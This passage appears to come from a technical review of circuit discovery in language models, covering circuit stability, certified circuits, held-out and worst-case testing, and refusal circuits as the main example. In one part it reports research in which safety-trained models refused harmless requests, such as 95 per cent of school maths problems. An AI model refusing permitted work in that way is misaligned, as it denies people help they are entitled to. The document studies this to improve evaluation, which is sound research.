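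Changing the discovery settings can change the circuit even when the prompts stay the same. On the later-year task, two configurations of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges, although each disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts. The choice of edges was still far from random. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 small under varied settings, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity*, which covers one model and one task, also found that circuits of a fixed size were more stable than random ones.

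Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight rows in the table meets this threshold. The threshold is strict for very small circuits, because replacing one edge out of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75. A refusal circuit with 10,000 edges would fall below 0.8 only if more than 1,100 of them were replaced.

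A better method can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) changes how EAP-IG weights its slopes. EAP-IG gives each step between the two inputs equal weight, even if a component's output hardly changes during that step. The new version weights each slope by the change in the output. Across several samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

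Even with the better method, different templates did not all give the same circuit. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The high overlap for paraphrases in the table may be because those circuits came from scores averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts. Someone studying refusal should therefore repeat the discovery within each template before pooling them. Otherwise, if "Write a manual on…" and "How would I…" prompts use different circuits, the average might not describe either one.

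### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use repeated discovery to decide what goes into the circuit. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt from the discovery set at random, with probability p_del.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining prompts and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their experiments) and count the votes for each component.
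4. Include a component if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its rate of non-selection is reliably above τ. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the component out of the final circuit.

With τ = 0.95, the test includes a component that appears in 990 of 1,000 reruns, excludes one that appears in 5, and abstains on one that appears in 700. It allows for sampling error and for evaluating thousands of components at once.

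The procedure comes with a guarantee against edits to the discovery set, where an edit means adding, removing or replacing one prompt. The number of edits it covers is the radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula works because an edited prompt can affect a rerun only if the rerun includes it. After r edits, a share p_del^r of the reruns contains none of the edited prompts, so their results don't change. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the vote by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

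For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so r = 5. For p_del = 0.5, the ratio is 0.86, so r = 0 and the guarantee doesn't cover even one edit. The table shows what a larger radius requires when τ = 0.95 and the discovery set has 100 prompts.

| p_del | Average number of prompts left | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 59 |

Anani and colleagues prove that each certified component keeps its majority under any r edits, which is weaker than their description of the certified circuit as unchanged. With p_del = 0.9, five edits could lower a component's vote from 0.95 to 0.54. That is still a majority, but a researcher who repeated the whole procedure on the edited set would abstain on that component and so drop it from the circuit.

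The language experiments used GPT-2 small, with 100 discovery prompts for each of three tasks: the name task, a harder version of it, and the later-year task. On new prompts of the same kind, the certified circuits and ordinary EAP-IG circuits both reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the certified ones had 58, 38 and 75 per cent fewer edges. On prompts with added distractions, the certified circuits' largest gain over the ordinary ones was on the harder name task, from 85 to 91 per cent. Anani and colleagues reported whichever combination of τ and p_del scored best on each test. The full model reached only 79 per cent, so the 91 per cent circuit was not a faithful copy of it. The settings also kept an average of only one to five prompts per rerun, so the votes came from circuits found on very little data.

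The image experiments gave much larger gains. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 object classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 50 ordinary photographs per class and a radius of 1. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, accuracy rose from 60 per cent for ordinary circuits to 94 per cent for certified ones, while the full model scored 7 per cent. However, each circuit was tested only on images from its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent. The circuits were also very stable, with a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds. Those runs changed the random deletions but used the same photographs, so they show that 1,000 reruns are enough for a stable vote.

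For a refusal circuit found on 100 weapons requests, a radius of 5 would mean that replacing any five of them with other prompts, even fraud requests, could not overturn the majority for a certified component. The guarantee would not cover replacing all 100 with fraud requests. It also does not cover what the circuit does on a fraud request, because it concerns only which components belong to the circuit.

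A certified component may also have little to do with harm. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a small pilot study. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, and by 24 per cent on ten new questions. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, with no sign of information about the particular city. A component that marks the start of the assistant's reply could likewise appear in every refusal circuit and win every vote. Resample ablation with a harmless twin is a better check for this than more reruns.

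### When several circuits do the same job

Low overlap may mean that the model has several circuits for the same behaviour, in which case even a perfect discovery method could return a different one each time. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Larger networks had more valid explanations, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Chat models learn many tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate from these networks to refusal.

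In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent, yet each produced the right name every time. Earlier work had found backup heads, which stay mostly inactive until an ablation disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from these backups because both circuits are part of the model's normal operation.

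The evidence for that last point is weaker than the evidence that both circuits exist. The researchers ran each circuit with every other edge set to zero, which is not how the model normally runs, and the search could adjust thousands of switches to fit a choice between two names. Removing the first circuit also reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained, so the second circuit did not simply take over. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit when they are active.

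How redundant a circuit looks also depends on how close the model is to changing its answer. In three small models, Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons that together could switch the answer to a two-step question. In 13 of 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it. This was true in only 4 of 13 cases where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense, since a small change almost anywhere in the model can switch the answer when the preference is weak. A refusal circuit may therefore look more redundant on borderline requests than on clearly harmful ones.

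More data can help separate redundancy from sampling error. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily as the discovery set grew from 8 to 128 images. If the overlap between refusal circuits rises similarly, the earlier disagreement was mostly sampling error. If it levels off well below 1 while the circuits do equally well on unseen prompts, redundancy becomes the better explanation. Refusal may well involve some redundancy, given the dormant refusal features that Prakash and colleagues found.

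Researchers can still test transfer when there are redundant circuits, but which circuits they should test depends on their purpose. Someone editing the model needs to test only the circuit being edited, while an auditor should test every circuit the reruns produced and report the range of scores. If ten circuits have faithfulness scores between 0.85 and 0.95 on fraud requests, it hardly matters which one the first search found. If the scores range from 0.3 to 0.95, any single circuit's score is poor evidence about how the model refuses fraud requests.

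## Testing on held-out prompts

Once repeated searches return much the same circuit, or a known range of circuits, the researcher can test the results on prompts not used in the search. A good score is stronger evidence of transfer when those prompts differ more from the discovery set.

### Splits from weakest to strongest

A split divides prompts into a discovery set and a held-out set. The table orders five kinds of split by how much the two sets differ. In this example, the discovery set consists of English instructions about weapons from AdvBench, a popular list of 520 harmful requests.

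| Split | Held-out prompts | What the two sets still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Other weapons instructions from AdvBench | Topic, style and often near-copies of the same prompt |
| New wording | Weapons requests written as questions or in slang | Topic and source |
| New source | Weapons instructions from another benchmark | Topic, and sometimes the very same prompts |
| New harm category | Instructions about fraud | Language and sentence form |
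| New language | Weapons requests in Tamil | The topic, but hardly any words |

A random split can be a very weak test. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that *AdvBench* is repetitive, with 24 prompts that contain the word "bomb" and are slight variations on one question. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of AdvBench, about five of those prompts will land in the held-out set and about 19 near-copies will remain in the discovery set. A random split is still a sensible first test because a circuit that fails it is unlikely to pass the other tests.

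*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is convenient for testing a circuit on new wording. It has 440 harmful instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 rewritten versions of each instruction. Some versions are questions, slang or misspelt text, and others are translations into languages such as Tamil and French. The versions that use persuasion or encryption are closer to jailbreak prompts. A researcher could find a circuit on 300 of the original instructions and test it on the other 140, first as instructions and then as questions. Both tests use the same requests, so any difference in score comes from the wording.

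Prompts from another benchmark may differ in topic, length and style all at once, so a low score on them won't show which difference mattered. It is better to vary one of these at a time first and combine the changes later.

New categories and new languages test different things, so the researcher needs both. A circuit that responds to English words for weapons might fail in Tamil, and one that responds to violence in any language might fail on fraud. Before running either test, the researcher should check that the full model still refuses the new prompts, because otherwise there is no refusal for the circuit to explain. Xie and colleagues found that models refused inconsistently across rewordings and less common languages.

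### Benchmarks that share material

A second benchmark may repeat prompts from the first. *JailbreakBench* (2024) contains 100 harmful requests, of which 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench or TDC, a 2023 competition set that HarmBench later absorbed, and 55 are original. Someone who found a circuit on AdvBench should therefore remove the 18 AdvBench prompts before testing on JailbreakBench, and someone who also used HarmBench should remove all 45 borrowed prompts.

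Xie and colleagues drew on about ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, to build SORRY-Bench. Only 26 of its 440 prompts (5.9 per cent) exactly matched earlier ones. But they had rewritten their prompts as instructions, so a reworded old question would not necessarily have counted as a match. They also compared the prompts for similarity and concluded that a substantial proportion were new or significantly altered. A researcher should likewise search for both identical text and near-copies.

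In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 instructions sampled from AdvBench, TDC and a third set. They chose among the directions using 32 HarmBench validation prompts and tested on 159 HarmBench test prompts. Because HarmBench contains TDC material, they filtered the sets so that no instruction appeared in more than one.

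Even benchmarks with no prompts in common may cover the same few topics. Xie and colleagues sorted the earlier datasets into their 44 categories and found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes dominated, appearing nearly three times as often as self-harm. A circuit that handles fraud well and self-harm badly could therefore get a good average on several benchmarks. Separate scores for each category or source would reveal this. *JailbreakBench* reports attack success separately for its three groups of prompts, and a circuit study could do the same.

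Public test prompts also become less useful with repeated use, because researchers adjust their methods until the scores improve. *MIB*, the benchmark for circuit-finding methods, has four sets of prompts for each task: one for finding circuits, one for tuning the method, a public test set and a private one. Researchers never see the private prompts. They upload a circuit, and the benchmark's server scores it. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the private prompts use names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set, so a circuit that depends on particular names should score worse on them.

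Two other parts of the design would suit a refusal study. *MIB* fixes the replacement prompt for every test prompt in advance, because a different replacement can change the task. It also focuses on tasks that a model gets right at least 75 per cent of the time. For refusal, this would mean using only categories of prompts that the full model usually refuses. *MIB* has no refusal task, but a colleague could withhold a few categories of harmful prompts from the researchers and score the finished circuit on them.

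*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes an entry that discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the training prompts were resampled. On most tasks in the private set, its circuits were about as close to the full model as those from the best existing methods. But for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, there were only 110 training prompts, and the entry's distance from the model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best method and 0.74 for random circuits. The entry combined three techniques, so it isn't clear which one failed, but selecting stable edges did not ensure a good held-out score.

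### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The researcher also needs harmless prompts, because a circuit that triggers refusal on every prompt would pass a test made only of harmful ones. Harmless prompts that look harmful are preferable, because a circuit that reacts to the word "kill" might trigger refusal of a question about killing a frozen computer program but probably not of a request for a cake recipe.

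XSTest tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts, and includes 200 harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench is larger, and its hard subset contains harmless prompts that models are especially likely to refuse. Its toxic subset contains 655 harmful prompts in ten categories, which *DACE* (2026) uses to test safety. Anyone who reports an OR-Bench result should name the subset, because the toxic prompts can't be used to measure over-refusal.

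The researcher should compare the circuit's refusals with the full model's. If the model wrongly refuses 20 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a faithful circuit should refuse those 20 and answer the rest. A circuit that refused none would behave better than the model but would fail to explain the model's wrong refusals. A circuit that refused a different set of 20 would match the model's refusal rate but could disagree with it on up to 40 prompts, so the researcher should also report agreement on individual prompts.

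### How models learn to refuse harmless cues

Harmless controls matter because safety training can teach a model to refuse in response to harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model learns from harmful requests paired with refusals. In one training example, the user asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Only part of the request is harmful, but the model learns to refuse the whole sentence, and may come to associate harmless cues such as "Explain the steps" or "filing cabinet" with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these cues refusal triggers.

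To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep everything else. The filing cabinet request became one about retrieving documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o refused to answer the cleaned-up request, they tried again. They then reworded each one at three levels, each further from the original, and gave all the versions to an "uncensored" Llama 3 model before and after safety training. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

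| Harmless request | Before training | Trained only on harmful requests | Trained with 80 per cent of the weight on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Light rewording | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Looser rewording | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Loosest rewording | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The last column is the best evidence for triggers. There, the training included harmless requests, and refusals fall from 71 to 45 per cent as the wording moves away from the harmful originals. In the column before it, the model refuses nearly everything, so the small decline is weak evidence of which cues matter. Xue and colleagues also found that the harmless questions a model refused produced internal activations closer to those for the triggers than the questions it answered did. This finding is a correlation, and commercial chat models may be less affected because the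 experiments used small models that the researchers trained themselves.

A test made only of harmful prompts can mislead badly. Xue and colleagues trained one model on harmful requests together with about 22,000 ordinary ones. It complied with 1.4 per cent of SORRY-Bench prompts and with none in two other harmful sets, but it also refused 95.75 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM-8K and 99.85 per cent of OR-Bench's hard prompts. When they replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones made from the triggers, the model refused only 1 per cent of the maths problems, although it still refused 59 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts and its compliance with SORRY-Bench prompts rose to 8 per cent.

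A circuit search that uses harmless twins can easily miss these triggers, because the swap doesn't change whatever the two prompts share. If both begin with "Explain the steps", the components that respond to that phrase get low scores and are left out of the circuit, even if they contribute to refusals. The circuit may then appear to respond only to harm, although the full model also responds to the phrase.

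A researcher can look for this by cleaning up the discovery prompts as Xue and colleagues did, then running the full model and the circuit on the cleaned prompts. If the model refuses many of them and the circuit doesn't, the circuit only partly explains the model's refusals. This control is closer to the discovery set than XSTest is because it keeps the same topics and phrasing.

### A test of transfer in both directions

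The most thorough held-out test of circuits so far comes from Rai and colleagues, in their study of data-driven circuit discovery. It covers four tasks, none of which is refusal:

- completing a sentence with the right name
- recalling which object is in which box
- adding numbers
- continuing a repeated sequence

The researchers made 32 variants of these tasks, each with 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. They compared only pairs of variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of boxes or the order of the names.

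For variants i and j, the test works as follows:

1. Find a circuit on each variant's discovery prompts, keeping 5 per cent of the model's edges.
2. Measure the faithfulness of both circuits on j's test prompts.
3. Subtract to get the shortfall, Δ(i→j) = f(Cj, Dj) − f(Ci, Dj), where C is a circuit and D a set of test prompts.
4. Draw two bootstrap samples of j's test prompts, score j's own circuit on both, and record the difference. Repeat this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the value that 95 per cent of the differences do not exceed.
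5. Count the transfer as a failure if the shortfall is larger than the noise floors of both variants.
6. Repeat the test from j to i.

In one case, the prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to name the object in a particular box. The circuit found on questions about the first box worked reasonably well on its own test prompts, with a faithfulness of 0.80, but failed when the position changed, scoring 0.27 on questions about the last box. The circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on them.

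The table gives the results for all 136 pairs of variants, across three models.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Small changes could stop a circuit from transferring, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X" caused failures in both directions in all three models, whereas the sequence circuits transferred between every pair of variants.

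Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer works only one way, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. In some of these cases, the search may simply have found a poor circuit for one variant. In Qwen, the three-box circuit scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the two-box circuit scored 0.82 on them and so counts as transferring. The three-box circuit fails to transfer to the two-box prompts, where it scored 0.82 and the two-box circuit scored 1.11. A researcher should require each circuit to do well on its own variant before interpreting a one-way result.

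The test also fails to detect circuits that are too strong. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on two-box prompts, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11. The shortfall is negative, so the eight-box circuit passes, even though it exaggerates the model's preference by almost a factor of two. With an upper limit on faithfulness, such as the 1.2 in the earlier example of a refutable claim, the circuit would fail.

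Some of the failures are small. In one pair that failed both ways, a circuit scored 0.92 where the target's own circuit scored 0.98. The shortfall was 5.9 percentage points, just above the noise floor of 5.3. More test prompts would lower the noise floor, so smaller shortfalls would also count as failures. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a shortfall matters, and then use the noise floor to check that the test can detect one of that size.

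The noise floor also omits variation in circuit discovery. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an edge overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Some of the shortfalls may come from an unlucky discovery sample, so the researcher should repeat the search for each variant.

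### The same test for refusal

To adapt this test, a researcher could use weapons and fraud requests as the two variants, matched in language, length and sentence form. Each request would need a harmless counterpart with the same number of tokens, so that the activations line up when the researcher swaps them. The researcher would then find a circuit of the same size on each variant and score both circuits on both test sets. The table shows an invented result with a noise floor of 0.06.

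| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on weapons requests | Faithfulness on fraud requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Fraud requests | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The weapons circuit falls short by 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 on fraud prompts, which is a clear failure to transfer. The fraud circuit falls short by only 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 on weapons prompts, which is within the noise. The fraud circuit appears to be more general, but the researcher should still run it on harmless questions about banking and the history of weapons. If the circuit refuses 40 per cent of these and the full model refuses 5 per cent, the circuit has transferred only to harmful prompts.

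Finding enough prompts is the main practical difficulty. Rai and colleagues used 800 per variant, while SORRY-Bench has only ten per category. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a test on ten would have a noise floor about 4.5 times as high as a test on 200. The median noise floor in their study was 5.6 percentage points, and at 4.5 times that, a circuit could lose a quarter of the behaviour undetected. SORRY-Bench is better suited to testing wording and language, since each rewritten version has 440 prompts. For harm categories, a researcher will probably need to write or generate new requests and check them for near-copies.

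### Why a broader discovery set can mislead

When a weapons circuit fails on fraud requests, putting both kinds of request into the discovery set may well raise the held-out score, but Rai and colleagues show why it might not produce a more general explanation. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition, on boxes and on an equal mixture of the two. Each discovery set had 600 prompts, and all three circuits had the same number of edges.

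| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are almost useless on each other's task, but the third does well on both. Of the third circuit's edges, 28 per cent appear in both of the other circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither. The third circuit looks much more like two mechanisms combined than a shared mechanism that the separate searches failed to find.

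The mixture can be uneven. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture of names and sequences did 88 per cent as well on names as the dedicated circuit when 30 per cent of the prompts were about names. The effect appeared in all ten pairs of tasks that the researchers tested with their main method, EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with a cruder method. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on boxes.

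A refusal circuit found on a whole benchmark could be a similar bundle, with separate parts for weapons, fraud and self-harm. It would score well on new prompts from all three categories. It might also do well on a fourth category that uses one of the same parts, but fail on a fifth. An auditor therefore couldn't take the high score as evidence of one general mechanism for refusing.

To check for a bundle, the researcher can find a circuit for each category and see which of these circuits contain each edge of the pooled circuit. Some edges will seem specific to one category by chance. If two equal-sized circuits from halves of the same data had an overlap of 0.58, about 27 per cent of the edges in each would be missing from the other. The researcher can get a baseline for the refusal circuit by splitting a single category in half and comparing the circuits found on the two halves.

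Rai and colleagues also tried to separate the mechanisms automatically. They recorded which edges mattered for each prompt, grouped prompts with similar patterns and found a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the two variants mostly fell into different groups. The groups' circuits had clearly separate roles in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. It may help researchers come up with categories to test separately, but they still have to run the tests.

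### Whether shared parts predict shared behaviour

Held-out tests take time, so it would be useful to predict from a circuit's activity where a behaviour will carry over. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this with 13 models in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They wrote 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87 per cent of the sums in digits, 36 per cent in English, 18 per cent in Spanish and 7 per cent in Italian.

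For each format, the researchers took the 1 per cent of MLP units that contributed most to the model's own answer, whether or not it was right. The overlap with the circuit for digits was 0.145 in English, 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian. Accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits shared about a quarter of their units. Models with more overlap were more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 in Italian was not statistically significant, and with only 13 models all three estimates are imprecise.

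The circuit also helped predict which sums a model would get right. An answer was almost always wrong when the units in the digit circuit contributed little to it, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when they contributed a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, this measure did at least as well as classifiers trained on the model's activations, although the model's uncertainty about its next token was a better predictor in Spanish and Italian. The method depended on finding the circuit with problems the model could solve, so for refusal, the discovery set would need to contain prompts the model reliably refuses.

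These results are compatible with the weak link between overlap and transfer in Rai and colleagues' study. Overlap can follow a trend across models and languages without predicting whether a circuit will work on a particular variant. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that the units two formats share may also perform different computations in each.

A researcher could find a refusal circuit on English weapons requests and measure how much it contributes on the same requests in Tamil. A low contribution would be a good reason to check whether the model refuses the Tamil requests at all. If it does, the English circuit is probably not responsible, and the researcher should look for another one on the Tamil prompts. A high contribution would be less informative, because the model might still comply for some other reason.

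## Testing on adversarial and worst-case prompts

The held-out tests above average over many prompts, and an average can hide a few serious failures. Suppose the full model's refusal score is 4 on each of 100 harmful prompts and the empty circuit's is −1. If the circuit scores 4 on 99 prompts and −2 on the other, its mean is 3.94 and its faithfulness is (3.94 + 1) / (4 + 1), or about 0.99. But on that one prompt the model refuses and the circuit complies, so the model's refusal there depends on something the circuit leaves out. This matters to anyone relying on the circuit because attackers look for unusual prompts rather than typical ones.

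Researchers can look for such failures by testing a large sample of prompts and examining those with the worst scores. They can also choose prompts on which they expect the explanation of the circuit to fail.

### The worst pairs in a million

Worst-case evaluation of circuits began with uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who tested three published ones. The first is the name circuit in GPT-2 small, usually called the IOI circuit after its task, indirect object identification. The second is the greater-than circuit, which performs the later-year task in the same model. The third is the docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation should describe next.

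For each circuit, they generated 1,000 clean prompts for the circuit to complete and 1,000 corrupted prompts to supply the replacement values for everything outside it. Pairing every clean prompt with every corrupted one gave a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's:

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every token t, where p is the model's probability for that token and q is the circuit's. The KL is 0 when the two agree on every token. If the model were certain of one token, a KL of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55 per cent. The probability would be 0.6 per cent at a KL of 5.15 and less than one in two million at 14.64.

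| Circuit | Corrupted prompts | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although the prompts used eight different objects. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

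The top ten pairs alone are weak evidence for this, because the other four all involved a basketball and the ten contain only six different clean prompts. A breakdown of the full sample by object is more convincing, since the circuit also did especially badly there on prompts about kisses and necklaces. Nobody has identified the components responsible.

The corrupted prompt can also cause a failure. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared the same corrupted prompt, in which the function had a parameter called "file", and the circuit's top answer was "file" in all seven. Some component outside the circuit was evidently passing that name along.

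The lower half of the table uses the milder pairing from the circuits' original tests. For IOI, the corrupted prompt then has the same object and place as the clean one. The mean disagreement falls from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of it came from swapping in a different object and place. The researchers defend the harsher pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on objects or places. Even with matched prompts, the maximum is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the ten worst matched cases they list, the circuit named the giver as the recipient, for example by having Jacob give a necklace to Jacob.

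The greater-than circuit did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases with unmatched prompts. The failures were also predictable. A span starting in 1694 has few valid endings, while a corrupted prompt starting in a year that ends in 01 allows almost any, so the two sets of probabilities are about as different as they can be.

A researcher who reports a maximum KL should check how the software calculates it. Wu and colleagues found that rounding can turn a very small probability into exactly zero, which makes the KL infinite. Working with log-probabilities throughout avoids this. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports errors in scores below about one millionth. These errors can affect which minor edges enter a circuit but have little effect on a search for its worst failures.

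### How many prompts a bound needs

A sample's maximum depends on its size, so it is hard to interpret alone. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead show how to put an upper bound on a high percentile. The researcher draws n prompts independently, sorts their KL values from lowest to highest, and takes the value at position (p + ε)n, rounded up. Here p is the percentile as a fraction and ε is a safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

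P(X ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1)

where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. The formula holds whatever the distribution of KL values looks like.

| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

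In the first row, with 59 prompts, the position is 0.99 × 59 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59, so the bound is the largest value. It fails only if all 59 values fall below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. The bound is loose because the largest value may be far above the 95th percentile. With 1,049 prompts, the bound on the 99th percentile is the sixth-largest value.

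Suppose a researcher tests a refusal circuit on 1,049 prompts and the sixth-largest KL is 3. The researcher can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of prompts from the same source would have a KL above 3. The result doesn't limit how large the KL could be on those prompts.

The draws also have to be independent. The million pairs in the harsher test were not independent, because each clean prompt appeared in 1,000 of them. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which gives 93 per cent confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. Likewise, rewording each of 100 harmful requests ten times produces 1,000 prompts but far fewer independent draws.

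Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution sampled. The IOI prompts draw on only eight objects, so the bound doesn't cover prompts with a ninth. A bound from AdvBench instructions covers only more prompts of that kind. Neither attackers nor ordinary users draw their prompts at random from AdvBench, so a bound on rare failures in live traffic needs a sample of that traffic.

### Prompts chosen to break the explanation

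A researcher who understands what a circuit is supposed to do can choose prompts on which it should fail. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did this for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The circuit's discoverers had explained it as a procedure that finds the names, discards any that is repeated, and outputs the one that remains. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", only "John" is repeated, so the answer is "Mary".

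If the prompt also repeats "Mary", the procedure has no name left to output. Nainani and colleagues therefore inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle, and in another version also added "Mary sat on a bench". They scored 200 prompts of each kind by taking the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong name.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
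| "Mary" appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit still gave the right answer on prompts where the explanation of how it works implied it would fail. Its output also favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did, and more than 2.5 times as strongly on the last set of prompts.

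The ablation caused this. On the original prompts, the repetition that mattered was always the second "John", so the circuit connects only that token to the heads that detect repeated names. When Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on the new prompts, mean ablation replaced the information about the second "Mary" with an average. Those heads could detect only that "John" was repeated, so later heads suppressed "John" and the circuit answered "Mary".

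In the full model, one of the attention heads that suppress repeated names divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". When everything outside the circuit is ablated, the same head gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the giver. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit answered correctly would have concluded that it transferred perfectly.

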